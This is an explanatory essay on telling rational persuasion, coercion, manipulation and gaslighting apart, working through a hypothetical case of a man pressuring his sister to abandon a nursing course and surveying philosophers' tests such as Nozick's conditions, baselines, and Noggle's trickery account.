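# Manipulation, gaslighting, coercion and persuasion: how to tell which one changed what a person wants

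## Four ways to change what someone wants

People change one another's plans by giving reasons, making threats, telling lies, or wearing down someone's confidence until that person stops relying on their own view. Philosophers call these, roughly, rational persuasion, coercion, manipulation and gaslighting, respectively. The force of a contract, a medical consent or an accusation can depend on which one applies. All four can lead to the same decision, so anyone judging the case has to look at how the decision came about.

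In a hypothetical case, Mara keeps the books for her family's roofing firm. She has a place on a three-year nursing course and plans to leave in September. Her brother Tom, who runs the firm, wants her to stay.

In one version of the story, Tom finds out what the course involves and tells Mara. The placements include night shifts, the teaching hospital is ninety minutes away, and she would have to live on her savings for most of the three years. He also tells her that nearly all the graduates find work, since that is true as well. She checks the figures with the college, thinks it over for a fortnight and decides to stay.

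In another, he tells her that if she enrols, the firm will never pay her the £20,000 it owes her in back wages. She cannot manage the course without the money and cannot afford to sue, so she stays.

Or Tom forges a letter in which the college states that four in five students with her school grades fail the first year. Mara has no reason to doubt it, and she stays.

The last version takes months. Tom moves invoices Mara has filed, then finds them in front of her. He denies conversations he remembers. When she objects, he tells her kindly that she has been muddled for a while and everybody has noticed. By August she no longer trusts herself with a decision of this size. She asks Tom what she should do, and he tells her to stay.

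### What changes in Mara

Tom is the influencer, the person who tries to change what someone wants or does, and Mara is the target. A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something a person wants because they believe it serves another goal. Suppose Mara's final goal is to look after sick people, and she wants to enrol because she believes the course will let her do that. In all four versions she gives up the instrumental goal of enrolling, but her final goal may well survive. If Tom threatened her, she still wants to be a nurse and will probably apply again once she has her money. If she read the forged letter, she still wants to be a nurse but thinks she can't become one. After months of misplaced invoices, she may have stopped wanting to be a nurse, or may no longer be able to tell whether she does.

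The forged letter and the campaign over the invoices both involve epistemic distortion, which means that Tom makes Mara's beliefs, attention or trust in her own judgment worse guides to the truth. The letter distorts one belief, while the campaign undermines her epistemic self-trust, her reliance on her own perception, memory and reasoning, and so also affects whatever she would later have used those faculties to check. Tom's threat involves no epistemic distortion, and it works because Mara sees her position accurately.

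Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own judgment and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns the ability to act, by asking whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentically theirs. The bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum offer a more usable test for single actions in *Autonomy* (2021). Roughly, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with sufficient understanding and sufficiently free of controlling influences, and if she decided, or could have decided, in the light of her own values. Each of Tom's bad methods raises a different problem under this test. The letter keeps Mara from having sufficient understanding, and the threat is a controlling influence. After months of gaslighting, Mara has let Tom decide for her, so it is doubtful that she meets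 the last condition.

### Working definitions

Rational persuasion is influence that works by giving someone reasons to weigh and leaving the decision to them. The influencer may still care a great deal about the outcome. DeGrazia and Millum describe a doctor who thinks her patient should not have back surgery, so she lays out the evidence on surgery and physical therapy and reminds him that his pain comes and goes. He decides against the operation, as she wanted.

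Coercion is influence through a threat that makes the consequences of refusing too bad to accept. The word also covers physical force. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates physical coercion, such as pushing or imprisoning someone, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats and requires the target to act. Only volitional coercion works through Mara's own decision, so it is the kind that matters here. Where it begins is partly a matter of convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* stipulates that the term excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. If Tom had only sulked, that usage would not count it as coercion.

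Manipulation is influence that works by interfering with how the target reasons, feels or decides. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and the main accounts define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Many treat lying as a form of manipulation, but DeGrazia and Millum put deception in its own category. They reserve "motivational manipulation" for getting someone to act on a desire that, on reflection, he would not think a sufficient reason. Their example is a doctor who sighs, looks her patient in the eye and tells him how bad she feels that he is leaving. If he stays out of guilt, she has manipulated him without threatening him or lying to him.

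Gaslighting is leading someone to distrust their own perception, memory or judgment without good grounds. The lack of good grounds is essential, because if Mara really were losing invoices, a brother who told her so would be giving her information she needed. Philosophers disagree about whether gaslighting must be intended. *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (2020) describes an agent who seeks control over another by undermining her conception of herself as an "independent locus of judgment and deliberation". Most writers consider gaslighting a kind of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists it among ten commonly recognised manipulative tactics, along with guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. This report treats it separately because it damages people's trust in their own perception, memory or judgment.

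These definitions classify influence by how it works, and its strength is a poor guide to its kind. DeGrazia and Millum point out that a threat to spill water on someone's shoes is still a threat, though most people would laugh it off, while few parents could refuse an offer to pay for a child's otherwise unaffordable chemotherapy. Tom might sway Mara far more with honest facts about night shifts than with his forgery.

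### Options and decisions

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguishes coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Tom's threat removes an option. Before it, Mara could leave and still collect her wages; now she can only do one or the other. She may reason perfectly well about the options she has left. The forged letter leaves her options as they were. The college would still take her, the firm would still pay her, and her real chance of passing hasn't changed. With the letter, Tom has damaged the way she chooses among those options.

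DeGrazia and Millum draw nearly the same line. They separate threats and offers, which alter the options or purport to, from deception, manipulation and persuasion, which alter how the target sees the choice. Their version shows a limit of Raz's contrast, because persuasion, like manipulation, leaves options alone and changes how people reach decisions and adopt goals. Only the word "perverts" in Raz's wording keeps honest argument from counting as manipulation. That word presupposes some standard of deciding well, and much of the disagreement over how to define manipulation is about that standard.

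Raz did think that coercion and manipulation have something in common, since both draw attention to independence, a condition of autonomy. In a passage that Penner reproduces in *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz says this condition "cannot be reduced to any of the others" and shows that "autonomy is in part a social ideal". On this view, even if Mara has a dozen other good careers open to her after Tom's threat, she has still lost something, because her brother now sets the terms on which she chooses. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's account is deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated.

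### What depends on the answer

Suppose that in each version Mara also signs a five-year contract with the firm. Her consent counts if Tom persuaded her, but probably not if he threatened her, since most writers hold that coercion invalidates consent. Hobbes disagreed, holding that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. The size of the threat also matters. Kiener imagines someone who threatens to break a person's windows unless they consent to something. The threat may be wrongful but too slight to void the consent, because the target may have other ways out or could claim compensation afterwards.

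On DeGrazia and Millum's account, the forged letter voids Mara's consent because it deceived her about a fact material to the decision. They hold that manipulation without deception does not void consent. In their example, a cancer patient refuses chemotherapy because of the nausea and hair loss. His doctors learn that he has a soft spot for a young colleague who reminds him of the daughter he never had, and they send her in. She listens to his stories, laughs at his jokes and scolds him a little, and he agrees to treatment. DeGrazia and Millum consider his consent valid because he had all the information and options he needed to decide by his own values. Many medical ethicists would disagree, since the view that manipulation undermines consent is widely held among them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. So calling Tom's conduct "manipulation" does not settle whether the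 contract binds Mara, which also depends on whether he lied to her and about what.

The gaslit Mara fits neither verdict well. Tom may have told her nothing false about nursing or the contract, and all her options remain open. But she signed because she had stopped treating her own objections as evidence. DeGrazia and Millum treat manipulated consent as valid because the target can still make a decision that reflects her values, an ability Mara may have lost.

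Blame follows a similar pattern. Suppose Mara had promised to share a flat near the college with a friend, who now loses her deposit. Coercion usually reduces the target's responsibility, but only in proportion to the threat. In another of Kiener's examples, a threat to break someone's windows does not excuse a killing. The threat of losing £20,000 could well excuse Mara for breaking her promise. Deception can also be an excuse. DeGrazia and Millum deny that manipulation alone is enough, so if Mara stayed because Tom made her feel guilty, she would still be responsible for breaking her promise and would owe her friend an apology.

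The four cases differ most in their remedies. Honest persuasion needs no remedy unless one of Tom's facts turns out to be wrong. To undo the threat, someone has to make the firm pay, and Mara should then return to her old plan without further help. In the forgery case, someone has to expose the lie. Once Mara knows the real failure rate, she can redo the reasoning, although by then she may have lost her place on the course. Correct information helps the gaslit Mara much less, because she has to assess it with the judgment that Tom taught her to distrust. She may even ask Tom whether to believe it. She first needs evidence that she can trust herself, such as her dated notes of where she filed things, or a colleague who remembers the conversations that Tom denied.

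### Naming the influence and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the identification question, whether an influence counts as manipulation, from the evaluation question, whether it was wrong. The answer to one limits the possible answers to the other, and careless combinations lead to absurd conclusions. A standard typology in bioethics, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, divides influence into rational persuasion, coercion by irresistible threats, and manipulation, which covers almost everything in between. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that this typology counts it as manipulation when a professor offers her students extra credit for attending a lecture, or when a man flatters his tired wife to cheer her up. If manipulation is always wrong, both have done wrong. Blumenthal-Barby recommends examining how the influence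 affected the person's autonomy and what the relationship between the two people allowed, instead of drawing moral conclusions from the category alone. This advice applies even to someone who keeps the word "manipulation", as most philosophers do.

Real episodes also rarely keep these methods as separate as the four versions of Mara's story do. Tom might threaten to withhold money he has no power to withhold, which would combine a threat with a lie. He might also use true facts about night shifts as part of his gaslighting. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow that combines several methods. A man named Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses him. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police, who believe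 they have talked him down, bring him back and suggest a night's observation, and the clinic admits him. Smith changed what the police believed, and he changed the admitting officer's situation until refusal was no longer practical. He had also told the officer his plan beforehand, in words that sound much like a threat. Noggle thinks it apt to call both manipulation, the first psychological and the second situational. On Raz's wording, what Smith did to the admitting officer looks closer to coercion, since it changed the officer's options.

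It is therefore safer to classify each act, and its effect on each target, than to look for one label that fits a whole relationship. The tests work best in order, starting with whether the influencer made a threat and whether he gave reasons, because these are the easiest for an outsider to check, often from messages and witnesses. The competing tests for interference with the target's reasoning come next, followed by the tests for whether someone led her to distrust her own judgment. If there was distortion, the next step is to trace how it affected her goals and ask whether the goal she ended up with is still her own. Wrongdoing is judged after these questions because it depends on the answers to all of them. AI systems and persuasive technology come after the human cases because several of the tests depend on what the influencer intended, and an algorithm that selects whatever keeps people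 on a platform may have no intentions.

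## Was there a threat, and were there reasons? Telling coercion from persuasion

Most modern work on coercion starts from an essay called "Coercion" that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick wanted a list of conditions that every case of coercion meets and nothing else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a slightly simplified version, in which an influencer coerces a target out of doing something if and only if:

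1. He aims to keep her from choosing to do it.
2. He communicates a claim to her.
3. According to the claim, if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to her than not doing it.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not do it.
6. Part of her reason for not doing it is to make that consequence less likely.

Tom's threat meets all six. He wants to stop Mara from enrolling, he tells her the firm will keep her £20,000 if she does, and she believes him. She stays, partly to protect the money.

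The sixth condition rules out coercion when someone complies for a reason other than the threat. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber. Similarly, Tom did not coerce Mara if she thought he was bluffing and stayed because she could see how frightened he was of running the firm alone.

The target also has to recognise the threat as a threat. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, gives the example of a man who shouts "One more step, and you are dead" at a walker, meaning that he will shoot. She stops because she thinks he is warning her about a loose rock overhead, so he has not coerced her. But a successful bluff does coerce its target, even though the target was free to act all along. Tom would therefore have coerced Mara even if he had no say over the firm's payments.

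Most philosophers accept the fifth condition, on which a threat that fails is only attempted coercion. Others, such as Grant Lamond, think of coercion as a technique that someone can use without success, and whether it succeeds may depend on the target's mood that day. This dispute is about threats that fail, so someone trying to explain a changed decision can ignore it.

Whether a statement is a threat or a warning depends on the influencer's motive. Suppose an employer says he will close the factory if the workers vote for a union. This is a threat if he would rather stay open and has committed himself to closing in order to deter the vote, but a warning if he would close anyway and is merely informing them. The case is harder if he would close anyway but announces it in the hope of deterring them. On Nozick's view, as the course handout explains it, the distinction depends on why the influencer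 would bring about the consequence. A teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail is therefore giving a warning, even if she says it to make him work, because she would fail him anyway. Critics may answer that the distinction is unstable if the announcement itself is meant to change behaviour. Still, an outsider can use it to assess a case. If Tom tells Mara he will sell the firm when she leaves, one can ask whether he would still sell once she had gone and he had nothing to gain by it.

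### Threats, offers and the baseline

Tom could have worded his threat as an offer: "Stay, and the firm will pay you what it owes." The money would still depend on her staying. Any offer can also be reworded as a threat, so the wording doesn't distinguish a threat from an offer.

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to take whichever of the proposal's two outcomes the target considers worse and compare it with what would have happened without the proposal, which philosophers call the baseline. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. For a robber's victim, the worse outcome is keeping her purse and getting hurt. Normally she would keep it unhurt, so the robber is threatening her. For a travel agent's customer, the worse outcome is going without the holiday, but she had no holiday to begin with, so the agent is making her an offer. For Mara, the worse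 outcome is enrolling unpaid. Without Tom's proposal she could have enrolled and been paid, so his proposal is a threat however he words it.

This works as long as everyone agrees on how things would have gone. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either what people predict or what they are entitled to. The two differ in his best-known case, in which an owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner says he will not beat the slave tomorrow if, and only if, the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, because the worst the slave faces is his usual beating, but it is a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. A slave who does the task to escape a beating is surely acting under coercion, so what normally happens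 is the wrong baseline for this case.

That baseline can also make an offer count as a threat. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a companion handout, reports an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, so by this standard "pay more or go without" would be a threat, even though he is only making them a worse offer.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* uses a moral baseline instead. On his view, a proposal is a threat if the influencer says he will leave the target worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights. For the threat to coerce her, she must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. This test gives the right answer for the slave, and for the merchant too, as long as he owes his customers no particular price. It also explains why, in Kiener's examples, an employer who says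 "Sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces, while one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not.

Judging threats against a moral baseline gives awkward results for law enforcement and blackmail. When a police officer tells a gunman to drop the gun or she will shoot, she may be within her rights, and he has no right to go unharmed while he aims at people. On Wertheimer's test she has not threatened him in the relevant sense and so cannot have coerced him, yet he drops the gun because he fears being shot. Much of law enforcement raises the same problem. So does a blackmailer who threatens to report someone's crimes unless he joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate and leaves the criminal no worse off than he is entitled to be, so this would not count as a threat either. Some defenders of moral baselines therefore add that a proposal is also illegitimate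 if it ties a permissible act to a demand that has no proper connection with it.

When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses whichever one the target prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him. Michael Gorr asked why the target's preference should count only when the baselines diverge, and proposed letting it decide every case. But people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's proposal a company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be coercing them.

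This dispute matters less than its length suggests to a reader who wants to know what changed someone's decision. The slave, the gunman's victim and the merchant's customers all decide in the same way. Someone who controls a consequence has tied it to their choice, and they understand their position well enough. The baseline determines whether to call that coercion, which matters most for consent and blame. Kiener notes that people who define coercion in morally neutral terms often concede that they cannot directly explain when it voids consent. It is therefore best to establish separately what the influencer proposed, what would have happened otherwise, and what the target was entitled to. In Mara's case the last two are the same. If the firm habitually failed to pay relatives what it owed them, the two would differ, and "stay and I'll pay you" would be an offer compared with the firm's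 usual practice but a threat compared with what she was owed.

Some philosophers think genuine offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island whom an employer offers barely enough to live on. The offer improves his position, but the employer has also prevented anyone from building boats, so the worker cannot leave to find better work. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, but it seems more accurate to say that the employer coerced him by keeping him on the island and then made him an exploitative offer. Joel Feinberg went further. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. He did nothing to cause the illness or her poverty, but Feinberg counts the offer as coercive because she cannot accept the consequence of refusing. Whether or not we call the offer coercive, the mother still wants her child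 to live and hasn't come to want the millionaire.

### What happens when the threat is gone

Tom's threat removed the option Mara liked best, which was to enrol and still be paid. She would rather stay and be paid than enrol without the money, so she stayed. The threat took away an option without changing her order of preference, which is why a coerced person usually keeps her old goal.

She usually knows why she gave way, too. Nozick's conditions require her to understand the threat, believe it and act partly because of it. If a friend asks why she isn't going to college, she can answer correctly. In the version with the forged letter, she would cite the failure rate without knowing that her brother had invented it. People in terror may be exceptions. According to an earlier version of the Stanford entry on coercion, Frankfurt thought a coercive threat must arouse a desire to escape the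 penalty so powerful that it moves the victim whether or not he thinks giving in is reasonable. Someone in that state may be unable to explain his reasons clearly afterwards. Few other philosophers require such an overpowering desire, and Mara, who thought about her savings and the cost of suing, did not need to feel one to be coerced.

The practical check is to remove the threat and see whether the person goes back to their earlier choice. If the firm pays Mara and she applies to the college again the following week, the threat was holding her back.

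She has to believe the threat is gone. Tom's promise to pay may not convince her after what he has said, but money in her account would. If the college has since filled her place or she has signed a lease near the firm, she may stay on even though she would have enrolled without the threat. In that case it is better to ask what she would choose if she could go back to the spring.

The check can also miss coercion that did occur. Nozick requires only that avoiding the threat be *part* of the target's reason. Suppose the night shifts and the long journey had already half persuaded Mara when Tom threatened her. The threat changed her decision in May, and by August she has learned enough about the placements to stay without it. She does not go back to her old choice, but Tom still coerced her in May. People who live under a threat long enough may also come to want what it once forced on them.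 A negative result therefore shows that something other than the threat keeps the decision in place now, and the next step is to find out what.

### Reasons as justifiers and as levers

*Manipulation and Influence*, a University of Sheffield thesis, illustrates persuasion, manipulation and coercion with a father, Jonathon, trying to get his son Timmy to go to bed. Jonathon first tries persuasion, telling Timmy that if he stays up he will be tired tomorrow and have a terrible day at school. When this fails, he tries manipulation, promising ice cream for breakfast that he does not intend to provide. Finally he turns to coercion, threatening to ban television for a week, and Timmy goes to bed. All three methods give Timmy a reason to go to bed, so giving someone a reason is not enough to make it rational persuasion. The tiredness differs from the television ban because Jonathon would not be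 imposing it as a penalty, and from the ice cream because it is real.

Writing about manipulation in 1995, the philosopher Claudia Mills distinguished between using a reason as a justifier, to support a conclusion, and using it as a causal lever, to influence someone. Even a bad reason can serve as a lever if it has the desired effect. A rational persuader also wants to influence people, but wants the reasons to do so because they are good. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mills writes that a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound".

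An outsider cannot see how Tom regards his reasons but can often see what he does when one of them no longer holds. Suppose the college tells him that the placements no longer include night shifts. He will tell Mara if he was using the night shifts as a justifier, but he has an incentive to keep quiet if he was using them as a lever. He also told her that nearly all the graduates find jobs, which counts in his favour because it weakened his own case.

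Persuasion can be rational even when the persuader's motives are selfish. Tom may care only about keeping his bookkeeper, and may stick to the facts because Mara is hard to fool. He is then using her reasons to get what he wants, but they are sound, she can check them and the decision remains hers. If Tom quotes a wrong failure rate from an old prospectus and believes it, he has not manipulated her on Mills's account. He has still misinformed her, and her decision needs the same correction as if he had forged the letter.

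Keith Dowding, a political theorist, sets a stricter standard for persuasion in a deliberative democracy, under which persuaders should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. This seems too strict as a general test. An atheist who reminds a Catholic friend what her church teaches about a decision is appealing to a reason he rejects, but it may be a good reason for her, and he isn't hiding anything.

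### Feelings and impressions

Much ordinary influence gives the target no new reason. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung may already know the risk and learn nothing new. If rational persuasion requires new facts or arguments, the picture isn't rational persuasion. Yet Blumenthal-Barby, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, thinks such images are not obviously manipulative. A plausible explanation is that the picture gets the smoker to give proper weight to a reason he already has.

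Critics often cite another frightening image, the "Daisy ad" from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, as manipulation. In the ad, which Noggle discusses, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion while a voiceover insinuates that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. The ad and the picture of the lung both work through fear, so the use of fear doesn't distinguish them. Smoking does cause the disease in the picture, whereas the ad encouraged viewers to fear Goldwater without showing that he was likely to start a war. Someone who thought he was that dangerous might defend the ad on the same grounds as the picture of the lung.

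Moral argument often depends on feeling too. A parent asks a child who has taken a friend's toy how she would feel if somebody took hers. The parent wants that feeling to change what she does. It would be strange to call this manipulation, because imagining the friend's position is the most direct way for her to understand why taking the toy was wrong. Someone can abuse the method, for instance by asking a juror to imagine being the victim and never the defendant, but there the fault is in presenting only one side.

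Dressing up for an interview is harder to defend as a way of giving reasons. A good suit on one morning is poor evidence of what the candidate is like on other days, and he wears it to make an impression that goes beyond the evidence. Most people would still find it odd to say he manipulated the panel. One reason may be that the panel expects every candidate to dress up, so they infer little from the suit except that he took the interview seriously, which is true. If he wore a borrowed military medal, he would be relying on them to infer that he had earned it, and they would have no reason to guard against that inference.

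One could widen the idea of a reason so that appropriate feelings count as responses to reasons. The smoking picture and the question about the toy would then count as giving reasons, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, we would still have to decide which appeals to emotion are manipulative.

### Frames and nudges

A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% mortality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Both statements describe the same odds, so they give the same support to having the operation. If the patient's decision depends on which one he hears, a difference in reasons can't explain it. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate because more patients then consent is, in Mills's terms, using the wording as a lever, even though the statement is true.

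A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level and the cake lower down gives customers no reasons to choose fruit. She does not hide the cake or charge more for it, but customers take more fruit. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call such arrangements nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices without forbidding any option or changing its price. Some nudges, such as nutrition labels, only give shoppers facts to weigh, though even a label may lead them to think about health rather than taste.

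Defenders of nudges argue that some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to state the odds somehow, and if she gives both figures, one must come first. Similarly, something has to go at eye level on a shelf. If every arrangement pushes people one way or another, they doubt that it can be manipulative to choose the one that helps people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia replies with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview on a train so crowded that he cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse Jones for deliberately making his rival late.

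The reply defeats the argument from inevitability, because people's constant exposure to accidental influence does not by itself permit anyone to influence them on purpose. But it does not show that the surgeon or the manager has done wrong. Jones harmed his rival for his own benefit when he could have stood still. The manager may be trying to help, and she has no equivalent of standing still, except perhaps arranging the food at random. Whether a nudge is manipulative depends on how it works, and philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make it so.

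We can check the effect of framing on one person much as we check the effect of a threat by removing it. The surgeon can give the patient both figures, explain that people tend to respond differently to them, and see whether his choice holds. If it does, the framing probably made little difference. If he changes his mind, he was relying on the wording. This is harder in the cafeteria, where many customers had no settled view before they saw the display.

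A nudge can also put pressure on people. Kiener reports a case from the philosopher Bryce Caloia, in which researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside shopping carts to make food shoppers more conscious of themselves and their weight. Caloia argues that the mirrors can shame obese shoppers, and that a heavy enough psychological burden may become coercive. Nobody threatened the shoppers, so the case does not count as coercion under Nozick's test. But a shopper who puts the biscuits back to stop feeling ashamed is avoiding a penalty, much as Mara was.

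### Why one scale is not enough

The mirrors fit better on a scale of pressure, such as Feinberg's "spectrum of force." It runs from outright compulsion through compulsive pressure, coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. Feinberg placed the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere in the range of manipulation or persuasion.

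A scale like this can place cases that a yes-or-no test for threats handles badly. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing is harder for her than for someone who has only heard an argument, but easier than for someone facing a serious threat. Nagging and emotional blackmail also fall between the two.

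Pressure is a poor measure of coercion if it means only how hard the target found it to refuse. Feinberg's account relies heavily on how unwelcome the target finds the threatened outcome and how much pressure she feels. According to the earlier Stanford entry, that account lets a very tempting offer count as coercive, and it treats a man who is terrified of being patted on the back as coerced when someone threatens to pat him.

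Even with a better measure of pressure, the scale has no sensible place for the forged letter. The letter puts no pressure on Mara, so if we judge it by how hard it is to refuse, it belongs near the bottom with simple requests. Yet it stops her from going to college just as surely as the threat does. If we moved it towards coercion because it works so well, the scale would measure effectiveness, and honest facts can be just as effective.

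Deception therefore needs its own scale, running from rational persuasion to outright lying. Sapir Handelman has suggested a similar map, with a third dimension for how much control the influence exerts. Tom's real threat is high in pressure and low in deception, the forged letter is the reverse, and a bluff is high in both.

The surgeon who quotes only the survival rate is still hard to classify. She doesn't pressure her patient or tell him anything false, so she scores close to zero on both scales, as rational persuasion should. But if his decision depends on her choice of words, something that neither scale measures has interfered with his reasoning.

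## Was the person's reasoning interfered with? Competing tests for manipulation

Nearly everyone agrees that Iago manipulates Othello in Shakespeare's play. People agree much less about whether a teenager who nags for a new phone is being manipulative, or a surgeon who quotes only the survival rate. Philosophers have proposed several competing tests, partly because some look for damage to the target's thinking, while others look at the influencer's methods and what he cared about.

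### Going around reason

In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Stern described manipulation as bypassing or subverting someone's rational or moral capacities, and many later writers have said much the same. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) examines bypassing and subverting separately because each raises different problems.

Someone who could make cinema audiences buy Coke by flashing a message too briefly to notice would bypass their reason altogether, though subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well. Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* borrows a more everyday case from the philosopher Eric Cave. A man has reluctantly agreed to see a play with a friend who has a partly suppressed compulsion to check her stove. On the way, he deliberately triggers the compulsion so that she will turn back and they will miss the play, which is what happens.

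Read literally, though, this test excludes nearly all everyday manipulation. Someone who gives in to flattery, guilt or nagging still thinks about what to do. Mara did too when she read the forged letter, compared the failure rate with her own grades and gave up the course. Some manipulators even depend on their targets' reasoning. Gorin imagines a researcher who needs terminally ill volunteers for a drug trial. The researcher tells patients truthfully that the new drug often has serious side effects but extends life twice as long as their current one. He leaves out that this means two months instead of one. His plan works only if the patients think about what he told them.

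Defenders of the test can broaden it to cover any influence that works other than by giving reasons. It then covers wearing a suit to an interview, showing someone a picture of a diseased lung, and much else that hardly anyone would call manipulative. Cohen thinks it would cover all of language. For example, "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, and listeners can tell which from the speaker's voice and manner, which are not reasons.

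Subverting someone's reasoning sounds more like manipulation, but Gorin describes a case in which a manipulator seems to leave it intact. Jacques believes that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments for atheism he can and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin and Cohen both say that James manipulated him. A defender of the test could answer that James did something monstrous through honest argument. That answer seems right if the only question is whether James damaged Jacques's reasoning.

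### Keeping the influence hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, it describes manipulation more generally as influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

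The surgeon's choice of wording fits this description if her patient doesn't know that it affects him. So does a prank that Gorin takes from the philosopher Carol Rovane. A woman takes her umbrella whenever her housemates have taken theirs. Someone who knows this removes every umbrella but hers from the stand, and she takes it. He has told her nothing false, but the trick would fail if she knew about it.

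Other influences work in the open. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes a father, Mike, who thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going to Brazil. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. Janice may know what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel. Teenagers who push a friend to smoke are also open about what they want.

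Defenders of the hidden-influence test have several replies. Radim Bělohrad holds that a manipulator hides his true intention. That fits Iago, who poses as a friend, but not a teenager who nags for a phone and openly wants one. According to Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, a defender could also say that open guilt trips are really coercion, or that a manipulator need only *intend* to hide his influence, even if the target sees through it. Calling guilt trips coercion would stretch the term to cover cases without a threat, since Mike doesn't say he will do anything to Janice if she goes. Requiring only an intention to hide the influence works for an advertiser whose tricks people have learned to spot, but not for the teenagers with the cigarettes. Jongepier and Klenk also point out that people often complain about adverts they can see are manipulative, which would make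 no sense if manipulation were hidden by definition.

Concealment is therefore only a warning sign. People often keep their intentions to themselves, and as Cohen notes, no general rule requires them to disclose what they intend.

### Trickery: what Iago does to Othello

Noggle's 1996 paper on manipulative actions starts from standards for states of mind. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, a desire should fit what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make the target fall short of one of these standards. Deception is then manipulation that aims to produce a false belief.

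Othello, a general in the service of Venice, trusts his ensign Iago. Iago wants to ruin him, so he tries to convince him that his wife, Desdemona, is having an affair with his lieutenant, Cassio. He drops hints and seems reluctant to explain them. He also warns Othello against jealousy, and although the advice is good, it makes Othello more jealous. When Othello demands proof, Iago plants a handkerchief that Othello gave Desdemona where Cassio will find it. Othello takes the handkerchief as evidence of the affair and kills Desdemona.

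Othello reasons throughout, so Iago hasn't bypassed his reason, but Othello's reasoning has faulty inputs. He believes in an affair that isn't happening. He fixes on the handkerchief and discounts Desdemona's denials. His jealousy is unwarranted because she has been faithful, and it gives him a desire to kill her that he would not otherwise have had. These faults depend on one another. When Iago's wife, Emilia, reveals that she gave the handkerchief to Iago, Othello stops believing in the affair and is no longer jealous.

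This test also handles appeals to emotion better than a test based on bypassing does. Noggle says it isn't manipulative to describe starving children in vivid detail if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering its proper weight. Barnhill makes a similar point with a second story about Mike and Janice, in which Janice has embezzled money from her company. Mike spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should return the money, and she feels guilty and does so. Mike makes her feel guilty in both stories, but in the first she feels more guilt than she deserves. Barnhill also thinks that a baker who puts cookies in an open window isn't manipulating people, because the smell is an acceptable reason to buy cookies. But it is a poor reason to buy a house, so Barnhill thinks that people who bake cookies before showing their house to buyers are manipulating them.

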